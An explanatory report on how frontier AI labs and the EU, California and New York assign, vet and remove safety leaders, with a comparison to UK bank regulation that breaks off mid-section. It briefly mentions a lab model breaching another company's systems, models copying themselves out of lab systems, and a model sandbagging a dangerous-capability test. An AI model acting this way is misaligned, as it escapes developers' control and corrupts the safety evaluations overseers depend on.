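# Vetting and removal of safety leaders at frontier AI labs

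## Who is responsible for safety at a frontier AI lab

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. At each one, a small number of people judge how dangerous a new model is and whether the company should continue training it, let its own staff use it, or put it on sale. The severe dangers they consider are help with making biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and a model that its developers can no longer control. A safety leader is anyone whose job makes them responsible for assessing or limiting such risks, including a chief executive who makes the final decision.

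Vetting a safety leader means checking their fitness and probity, both before they take the post and while they hold it. Fitness is having the competence, experience and time the post needs, so someone who can't tell a good model evaluation from a bad one lacks it. Probity is honesty, integrity and financial soundness, which an assessor judges mainly from past conduct. A skilled evaluator who once hid a bad result from a board would have a probity problem. Financial regulators check senior bankers for both, and the UK's Senior Managers Regime also holds each of them accountable for a defined area. AI labs, by contrast, pick and remove their safety leaders themselves.

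Most of what outsiders know about these posts comes from the labs' safety frameworks, in which companies describe the model capabilities that would be dangerous and the precautions they plan to take. Anthropic published the first framework and 11 other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks in their AI laws. The frameworks deal mainly with models. Their passages on people are short, and working out who decides what takes some close reading.

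### Four powers

Being "in charge of safety" can mean any of four things, and a person can have one of them without the rest.

An adviser examines a model and makes a recommendation, which someone else may ignore. An approver can block a release by refusing to sign off on it. A person with the power to stop can halt something already under way, such as a training run or a product on sale. This power is separate from approval because an approver acts only when a colleague brings them a decision, and nobody does that when a training run goes wrong overnight. Finally, somebody has to explain the decision afterwards to a board, a regulator or a court, and bear the consequences if it was a bad one.

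An impressive title often brings only the power to advise, though outsiders tend to assume it brings more. Conversely, a board sometimes has the legal right to stop a project but learns about it too late to do so.

Both leading labs paused releases or training in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). OpenAI had paused training for two weeks in August and put its largest planned run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another,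 Astra, appeared as if it might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. Both companies can therefore stop work, but it is harder to establish whether anyone other than top management could have made them do so.

### Anthropic's officer and chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It provides for one dedicated safety post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who is responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer has six listed duties, and the list is open-ended:

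1. to propose updates to the policy as needed;
2. to approve relevant decisions on developing or deploying models, based on the company's risk assessments;
3. to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
4. to oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources;
5. to receive and address reports of possible noncompliance;
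6. to make judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The post's most important duty is approving decisions about models. The power to interpret the policy may matter nearly as much, because the current version leaves so much to judgment. Earlier versions listed the controls required at each level of capability. Anthropic came to think such lists were too rigid for future models. It now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make for the safety of its systems, and somebody has to decide whether that argument is good enough.

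Anthropic makes that decision mainly when it prepares its Risk Report, which it has committed to publish every three to six months. The company's experts assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise. The chief executive and the officer then receive the report and the feedback, and together make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it.

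The policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. The natural reading is that both must approve, which gives the officer a veto over the chief executive. But the policy also has no rule on who appoints the officer, how long the term lasts, or who can end it. If the chief executive can replace the officer, they could use that power to get around a veto.

In practice Anthropic has filled the post from among its founders. It announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, would succeed another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but also has a lot of money at stake in the company. Kaplan held more than 242 million shares on 30 September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic bars the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having any financial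 interest in the company, but its policy sets no such condition for the officer. The founders' pledge to give 80% of their equity to charity, mentioned in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, reduces this concern but does not remove it.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, sit above the officer and the chief executive in this process. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the officer first approve a Risk Report, then promptly send both bodies the report, the decision and the internal feedback.

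The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. A company arguing from marginal risk might concede that its model could help an attacker, but argue that a rival's model already gives the same help, so one more makes little difference. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure would be most tempted to use this excuse. However, the policy doesn't assign the board or the Trust to judge whether the argument played a major role. That seems to be one of the questions of interpretation left to the officer, who would then be deciding whether his or her own decision needs a second opinion.

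The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Outside review is compulsory when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each determine that too much is missing.

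Staff who think the company is breaking the policy can report it, anonymously if they choose. They can choose among recipients who include the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. There is no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares approval power with the officer. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of any that Anthropic has substantiated and that involves a material safety risk.

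Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors in highly capable models but can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when all its competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't match. It also reserves the right to pause in other circumstances. The company as a whole makes these promises, and the policy doesn't give any one office the authority to order a halt.

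### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

In an ordinary American company, the stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive hires everyone else. Anthropic changed how directors are elected. It explained in 2023 that it expected AI to have very large effects on people who own no stock in the company and sign no contracts with it, and that directors who answer only to stockholders would have little reason to weigh those effects. It therefore created Class T stock, which only the Trust holds and which carries the right to elect and remove a growing number of directors.

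The Trust is designed to have five members with no financial stake in Anthropic and with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. The trustees' job was to see that the company's leadership has reasons to take catastrophic risk seriously when the stakes are highest. Anthropic didn't expect them to get involved in daily business.

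When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Anthropic's board, the company said that Trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. The other six directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the papers Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing.

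NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, from the same filing, that the trustees could not dismiss Dario Amodei directly. They would have to replace unwilling directors with ones willing to dismiss him, then leave the board to act. This is workable if the trustees have weeks, but it is a poor way to stop a particular model from being released within days.

The Trust also shares power with Anthropic's seven co-founders. Through a company called Founder LLC, they control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Because the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, Anthropic doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei,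 on that committee.

Anthropic described the Trust in 2023 as an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the Trust's power grows. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he's right about the founders, the trustees are much more independent of outside investors than of the people who run the company. Perhaps the founders intended this, since Anthropic set out to guard against investors pressing for revenue.

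### OpenAI

OpenAI divides the work among more people. Its main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework* (second version, April 2025), gives the central role to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from the company's safety teams.

Before OpenAI deploys a new frontier model, staff run automated tests and report the results to the company's Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones. "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final decision on all of the group's recommendations. The group decides only narrower questions itself, such as whether a borderline model falls under the company's Preparedness Framework.

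The Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leadership. Under the framework, its recommendations should be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing severe risk. The first version, from December 2023, defined the leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and had the leadership appoint the group's members and chair. The person receiving the advice therefore chose the people giving it. In spring 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that the chair rotates on a one-year term. Sandhini Agarwal was chair at the time. The framework doesn't name the members. OpenAI said the short term was partly meant to bring in fresh eyes, but it also gives each chair little time to build enough standing to challenge the leadership.

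OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above the staff. The company set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several senior employees. By September 2024 Altman had left, and Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general published her conditions for not objecting to OpenAI's restructuring. They allow the committee to require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own thresholds would permit it. On paper, this is the strongest power to halt a release that any lab has given to people outside its management.

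It is less clear how often the committee gets the chance to use this power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a company post from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. According to the post, the company's determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The wording might just be loose, or it might mean that some decisions reach neither body.

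OpenAI hired a head of preparedness in 2026 to prepare for and mitigate severe risks. Under OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, this official is one of several who may propose updates, but the legal department runs the process and decides which ones the company needs. Accounts differ on how large a team the head of preparedness leads. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

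OpenAI created the newer post, vice president of research and safety, in July 2026 for Mia Glaese, and the safety teams now report to her, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that safety work should have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches. He has a point, since a safety team that first sees a model a week before launch can do little except object. But one executive is now responsible for both improving models and holding them back, and when those aims conflict, she weighs them privately, where no board can observe her reasoning. Early evidence of how she handles this is mildly encouraging. In August, with training runs on hold, Glaese said that staff would be unable to proceed for as long as it took to meet the new requirements, as quoted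 in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not assign either compliance duty to a named executive.

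Under the 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation has no stockholders, and the chain of responsibility ends with the Foundation's directors, a small group that chooses its own successors. At Anthropic, the chain similarly ends with the Trust, whose members also choose their successors.

| Post or body | Main power | Superior | Who appoints |
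|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves, jointly with the chief executive | No rule in the policy | No rule in the policy |
| Anthropic: chief executive | Approves jointly; announced the November 2026 pause | Board | Board |
| Anthropic: board | Approves policy changes, and reports that lean on marginal risk | Trust and stockholders | Trust elects the majority; stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of votes, elect the rest |
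| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approves reports that lean on marginal risk; elects and removes directors | None, though a stockholder supermajority can change its powers | Sitting trustees |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Advises | OpenAI leadership | OpenAI leadership, under the 2023 rules |
| OpenAI: head of preparedness | Proposes updates to the legal framework | No rule in the legal framework | No rule in the legal framework |
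| OpenAI: vice president of research and safety | Runs the safety teams | Post is newer than both frameworks | Post is newer than both frameworks |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Oversees; can halt a release | Foundation board | Foundation board |

OpenAI's half of this table may become outdated, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023.

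### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three labs have published much less about who holds these powers. Google DeepMind comes closest to a clear answer. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, corporate governance bodies review and approve the response plan when a model reaches a warning threshold. Its examples of these bodies are two councils inside Google DeepMind, one for the safety of artificial general intelligence and one for responsibility and safety, and a compliance council at Google. Google said in April 2025 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the first of these councils, but the framework does not require any one person's consent.

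Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, left release decisions to a group of senior leaders without listing their job titles. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 provided for "risk owners", each responsible for one area, such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. Bank regulators want a similar arrangement, with one person responsible for each risk. But xAI didn't publish the owners' names, or any rule on whether an owner could block a release.

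Google, Meta and xAI have no outside body like Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Foundation to pick their directors. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so the founders can decide who sits on each board. xAI has belonged since February 2026 to SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive. SpaceX's recent stock market listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times. A risk owner at xAI who wanted to hold back a model against Musk's wishes would have few people to appeal to.

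## How labs name and appoint their safety leaders

Anthropic voluntarily promised in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, as GovAI notes. The EU, California and New York have since adopted rules on how frontier labs must manage severe risks. For the most part, these rules don't require each lab to name a responsible person, a requirement familiar from banking.

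### What the law makes labs name

The EU comes closest, with a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that gives developers one way to comply with its AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the model-testing organisation METR, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has declined and must demonstrate its compliance some other way. The guide gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission.

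Signatories promise to define who is responsible for "systemic risks", the Code's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides this responsibility into four jobs:

- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves, and the response to serious incidents.
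- Support and monitoring means helping with that work and checking it, which includes carrying out risk assessments.
- Assurance means telling the board, or a similar independent body, whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

A lab can distribute these jobs to suit its own structure, but the Code describes one arrangement that is good enough. A board committee handles oversight. The executives who run research and products own the risks their work creates. At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring, and must not also be responsible for research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance.

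The bar on combining monitoring with research is the only condition in these laws that restricts who may hold a lab's safety post. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, could not do the monitoring job under this rule because she is also responsible for research. Jared Kaplan might have the same problem at Anthropic, where he became Responsible Scaling Officer while serving as chief science officer. Neither company is necessarily breaking the Code, since each could give the monitoring job to a different executive or argue that its own arrangement works just as well.

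Signatories must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a framework that describes how they have allocated the four jobs. The framework can list posts and committees without naming anyone. The public may see less, since the Code requires labs to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where necessary.

California's law is looser. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including the "internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out the rest. A developer could satisfy this by describing a committee. However, as Kodama and Chen point out, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A developer could therefore be fined for leaving a safety officer's post empty only if its framework promised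 one, which gives developers a mild incentive to be vague.

New York nearly went further with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which state lawmakers passed in June 2025. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bill required each large developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it.

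The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article that contained the clause and substituted a new one without the clause. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new article has the same phrase about internal governance practices as California's law. The amendment was largely meant to bring the two laws closer together, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests. Baker McKenzie's summary describes the older text, so the date of a summary matters.

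New York added what Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, calls a registration-style disclosure programme, which California lacks. Every two years, a large developer must file a statement with a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, naming three contacts. Their job under the act is to receive government inquiries, so all three could be lawyers with no say over any model. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but not the contacts' details.

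The same statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held developer. New York will therefore know much more about who owns a lab than about who runs its safety work. The office could ask for the safety leader's name without new legislation, because it decides what information the statement must contain and can write further reporting rules.

The most demanding proposal, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, never became law because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The bill would have required developers to designate senior personnel to make sure that employees and contractors complied. It also included officer certification, in which a senior executive signs a statement to the authorities and so becomes personally associated with its contents. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have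 signed a statement of compliance for the state's attorney general every year, and also within 30 days of the developer first releasing a model or putting it to practical use.

The signed statement had to assess what harm the model might do and how likely the company's safety protocol was to fail to prevent it. It also had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including which materials they had read, what testing supported the statement, and which outsiders they had relied on. An officer who hadn't checked compliance would therefore have had to lie in the statement. An outside auditor would separately have assessed whether the company had properly designated and empowered its responsible staff.

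The bill would have had a chief technology officer sign the certification. That officer is usually in charge of building the models, and so would have had an interest in finding everything in order. But an executive at that level can get problems fixed, whereas a safety specialist lower down might only be able to refuse to sign.

| Rule | Status | What the lab must name or sign | What the public sees |
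|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to signatories | Who holds each of four responsibilities | A summary, where necessary |
| California SB 53 | In force | Internal governance practices | The framework, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Replaced | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | The safety protocol, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act, March 2026 text | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Internal governance practices; three contacts | The framework, with redactions; a list of developers without their contacts |
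| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Senior personnel; yearly statement signed by a top officer | The safety protocol and audit report, with redactions |

None of these rules gives an outsider the power that bank regulators have to refuse an appointment. The EU's AI Office receives a description of who does what, but has no say in who is appointed. New York's law is somewhat like licensing, in that a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current statement on file, but the state office cannot reject a statement because it doubts that someone can do the job. Even under SB 1047, the auditor could only have criticised the company's choice in a report.

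### Setting the requirements

No law sets a standard for who can lead safety work at a lab, so each lab writes its own, if it writes one. The most detailed public example is OpenAI's job advertisement for its *Head of Preparedness*, who leads the technical work of testing for severe risks and designing safeguards.

OpenAI listed its criteria under the words "You might thrive in this role if you", which makes them more like guidance than strict requirements. It wanted deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field. It also wanted experience of designing or running rigorous evaluations of complex systems, and of leading technical teams or projects that cut across a research organisation. Candidates were expected to be comfortable making high-stakes technical judgments under uncertainty and able to bring colleagues with different interests to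 an agreement. Experience in cybersecurity, biosecurity or deceptive behaviour by models was "nice to have". The list included no minimum years of experience or specific qualification.

Someone who met all these requirements would probably be fit for the job, but almost none of them concern probity. OpenAI did not ask for a record of candour with boards or regulators, a declaration of conflicts of interest, or any sign that candidates had ever stopped a project their employer wanted to finish. It did ask for someone who could balance scientific depth with "shipping high-quality work on tight timelines". That is reasonable, because colleagues will learn to work around a safety team that always delivers late. Still, a company mainly worried about its safety chief giving in to commercial pressure would have worded the requirements differently.

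The terms of employment add to this concern. The job paid $555,000 a year plus equity, and eligible employees could also receive performance bonuses. It was "at-will", so OpenAI could end it at any time without giving a reason. OpenAI could also change the pay based on individual performance, company results or market conditions. These terms are ordinary for a senior job at an American technology company, but the person in this job might have to recommend delaying a profitable model while owning part of the company selling it, and their pay could fall after a bad year.

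Anthropic has published no comparable list for its Responsible Scaling Officer, whom its current policy describes as "a designated member of staff". It has, however, written a short fitness and probity test for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have significant experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including how such evaluations can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid, so a firm that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue would be a poor choice. The people doing the review, and everyone above them in their own organisation, may not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic, which rules out relatives, romantic partners and housemates.

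Anthropic publishes fewer credential requirements for the officer who approves a risk assessment than for the reviewer who comments on it afterwards. It couldn't apply all of the reviewer requirements to an employee, but it could easily apply those about expertise and require the officer to disclose any interests that would disqualify a reviewer.

Few people would question whether Kaplan or Sam McCandlish, the previous officer, understands the technology. Kaplan, a physicist, led some of the best-known research on how language models improve as developers make them larger, and McCandlish worked on it with him. The lack of a standard for the role will matter more when Anthropic has to replace Kaplan with somebody less distinguished, because nothing in the policy would stop the company from appointing an administrator chosen for loyalty.

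Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic describes the mix of experience it wants on the Trust as a whole, but publishes no other requirements for individual trustees.

### Searching for candidates

OpenAI searched publicly for a head of preparedness. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the opening on X on 27 December 2025 and warned that the role would be "a stressful job", Fortune (2025) reported. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, OpenAI created its preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, and later moved him to work on AI reasoning.

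Altman's post and the advertisement described the job somewhat differently. The harms he mentioned included damage to users' mental health, a subject of several lawsuits against the company at the time. The advertisement focused on severe risks from new capabilities and gave cyberattacks and biology as examples. Candidates might reasonably have wondered how much of the job would be preventing catastrophes and how much would be dealing with problems in an existing product.

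OpenAI's search lasted a little over five weeks. On 3 February 2026 Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. That is fast for a post of this importance, although the company may have been talking to candidates before it advertised.

Scandinaro's public record shows fairly little of the kind of experience OpenAI had asked for. Mint took his work history from his LinkedIn profile. He had been a member of technical staff at Anthropic since May 2025, about nine months. Before that, he spent more than two and a half years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on synthetic data (artificially generated training material) for Gemini models. He had also worked at the data analysis company Palantir, at Unity Technologies, which makes software for building video games, and at Everyday Robots. Based on Tang (2026), *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000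 with hire from rival Anthropic*, the profile appears to have previously listed him as a member of an AI safety team at Anthropic, though Tang doesn't specify where the listing appeared.

On this evidence, he had worked at two leading labs and knew how they develop models. Product managers also spend much of their time getting engineers, researchers and lawyers to agree, which was one of OpenAI's criteria. But the published history doesn't show that he had designed rigorous evaluations or led a technical team. He may well have done both. A LinkedIn profile is a poor guide to what someone did at a secretive company, and Altman presumably learned much more in interviews. Outsiders cannot check, and OpenAI has not published an assessment of him against its own criteria.

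Hiring from a rival also makes vetting harder. The people best placed to judge Scandinaro's safety work were his colleagues at Anthropic, who compete with OpenAI and probably have to keep the details of that work confidential. Banks have a similar difficulty when they hire from each other. With only a handful of frontier labs, it's hard to see how a lab could avoid this except by promoting from within.

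Anthropic promoted from within. Both of its known Responsible Scaling Officers were co-founders, and there is no sign that the company advertised the post. OpenAI created the job of vice president of research and safety for Glaese, so there was presumably no open competition for that either. The advantage of an internal candidate is that the company has watched them work for years and knows how they behave under pressure. It also knows whether they tend to make trouble, and could use that to avoid appointing anyone who does.

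### Screening the chosen candidate

OpenAI's advertisement included a standard paragraph about pre-employment background checks. California's Fair Chance Act generally bars employers from looking into a candidate's criminal record before making a conditional offer. Before withdrawing an offer because of a conviction, the employer must consider how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and whether it bears on the job.

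In its advertisement for someone to lead its preparations for catastrophe, OpenAI explained why it cares about criminal history in a passage addressed to workers in part of Los Angeles County. It said employees have to protect computer hardware from theft, return it when they leave, and keep information confidential. These are good reasons, but they would apply equally to a junior engineer. The advertisement mentions no additional check for this role.

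Labs also face insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal, leak or sabotage something valuable. The most valuable thing to steal from a frontier lab is a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Signatories of the EU Code must set a security goal that covers insider threats, which Kodama and Chen note include a model that copies itself out of the company's systems. California and New York require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company.

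Screening staff is one way to reduce this risk, but the labs publish little about how they do it. In its policy, Anthropic promises to share its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all "regular-clearance" staff. These clearances are apparently Anthropic's own levels of access. The policy doesn't cover how employees qualify for a higher clearance, or whether the Responsible Scaling Officer undergoes any special screening.

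A government security clearance is an official decision that a person may see classified information. In the United States, a federal agency has to sponsor a company employee's application, and investigators then look into the applicant's foreign connections, debts, drug use, criminal conduct and honesty in answering the questions. OpenAI's advertisement did not ask for a clearance, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require its officer to have one. It isn't public whether Scandinaro or Kaplan has one. A clearance could be useful in either job, since governments have secret information about weapons programmes and foreign hackers that would help a lab judge which threats are realistic.

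None of these checks shows that somebody is competent in AI safety. They are designed to find people who can't be trusted with property or secrets. Suppose a new model does badly when a lab tests whether it can help someone make a dangerous virus. The model may lack the knowledge of biology, the testers may have asked their questions clumsily, or the model may have detected the test and held back. The head of preparedness has to work out which of these is true before the model is released, and criminal and financial checks don't show whether a candidate can do that.

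Security screening doesn't cover most of what matters about honesty. An executive who once persuaded a board to stop worrying about an alarming test result by leaving out half of it could still pass a check for crimes, leaked documents and bad credit. A researcher who took a safety concern to a regulator might look to an insider-risk team like someone who can't keep secrets, even though that history could be the best available evidence that they would stand up to a chief executive. A lab that relied on security screening to judge character might therefore reject some of the people it most needs.

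### Making the decision

Altman presented the choice of Scandinaro as his own. He called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role" and said the two would work together very closely. Neither Mint nor Tang mentions any involvement by the board or its Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have met him or seen a shortlist, but if so, OpenAI didn't emphasize it.

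Chief executives normally choose senior employees, and a safety leader whom the chief executive dislikes may struggle to get anything done. But Altman also heads the leadership that makes the final decision on releasing models, and part of the head of preparedness's job is to give that leadership bad news. A candidate who understands this might reasonably conclude that too much bad news would be unwelcome, whatever Altman intends. The committee could easily reduce this problem by talking to the finalist without Altman in the room, and nobody would have to give up the right to choose.

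Anthropic's choice of Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to trace because the policy has no rule on who makes it. The Trust is more open about its own appointments. According to the company's announcements, existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Anthropic (2026) used this wording in January when it announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined the Trust and that two of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms.

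It is unclear from the announcements whether being consulted lets Anthropic only comment on a candidate or, in practice, block one. When Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, became a trustee, Anthropic published a statement in which he mentioned his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and with the Trust's team. It is sensible to meet a company's leaders before agreeing to help oversee them, but the conversations also gave the Amodeis at least a chance to form a view of someone who would later help choose the directors above them.

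Neither Fontaine nor Cuéllar came from machine learning. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council, at the State Department and in Congress. Cuéllar had been a justice of the Supreme Court of California and was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their backgrounds seem reasonable for choosing directors, but less obviously suitable for deciding whether to approve a Risk Report, which trustees must do when the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk. They would have to rely on advisers for the technical part.

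Cuéllar's appointment also raises a question that a test of financial stakes would miss. He had co-led the California working group on frontier AI whose principles legislators praised in the opening findings of SB 53, and he then joined a body overseeing one of the companies the law regulates. There is no suggestion that he acted improperly, and his knowledge of the subject was surely one reason to want him. An outside assessor would probably have approved him, but would first have asked about his role in the working group and might have published the answer.

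### Announcing the appointment

The public announcement is the most visible step in an appointment but often the least informative. Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment on X. In his own post there, Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI and said there was little time to prepare. This was useful evidence that he took the danger seriously, but the posts, as reported, didn't explain what he could block, whom he could go to if Altman overruled him, or who could dismiss him. As Constantin described, by mid-August the Financial Times and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about whether his team still existed.

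Anthropic's announcements of new trustees give more detail, including a biography, the selection rule and the ban on financial stakes. The January announcement also named the departing trustees. Anthropic also announced Kaplan's appointment as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, but the section of its current policy that creates the post doesn't name him, so readers have to find the name elsewhere and may not know whether it is still current.

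California and New York do not guarantee that the public would hear about a change in a lab's safety leadership. A large developer in either state must publish any material modification of its framework within 30 days, along with its reasons. This rule would probably reveal that a company had abolished a safety officer post promised in its framework. But the company would not have to disclose that it had replaced the officer with someone more compliant, because the framework would stay the same.

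## How financial regulators vet senior people

A UK bank needs regulatory approval to appoint a chief risk officer, whose role is roughly that of a safety leader at an AI lab. The chief risk officer measures the risks of business that colleagues want to do and tells the board when those risks are too large. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that tries to keep banks and insurers sound, makes the decision. It needs the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Until the PRA decides, the candidate can do the job only as temporary cover.

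### Why the UK rebuilt its system

Before the 2008 financial crisis, UK regulators already vetted senior bankers under the Approved Persons Regime, and they approved the people who ran the banks that collapsed. Mondaq's *UK SMCR Reform* (2025) traces the present system to the crisis and to *Changing Banking for Good*, a 2013 report in which a parliamentary commission criticised the old regime. One of the commission's main complaints was that regulators checked bankers when they were appointed but didn't specify what each one was responsible for. After a failure, executives could say that they hadn't known about the problem, or that everybody had taken the decision together.

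The replacement began with banks in 2016 and was extended to other financial firms in stages through 2019. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each person in a top post needs regulatory approval and a written record of their responsibilities. The Certification Regime requires firms to vet less senior staff themselves, and a set of conduct rules applies to almost everyone. About 62,000 people held at least one senior manager post in 2023/24, according to FIN's *FCA reports on secondary objective progress* (2024).

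The UK already had a fit and proper test when its banks failed, which suggests that such a test alone may not be enough for AI labs. The rules the UK added afterwards mostly make clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### One candidate, step by step

Suppose a large British bank wants to hire Ruth, who manages credit risk at a rival, as its chief risk officer. The main rules are in the PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), which took effect in April.

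Ruth's new post must be independent, with distinct responsibility for managing risk, so she could not also run a lending division. A small bank may give the job to another senior person, provided there is no conflict of interest.

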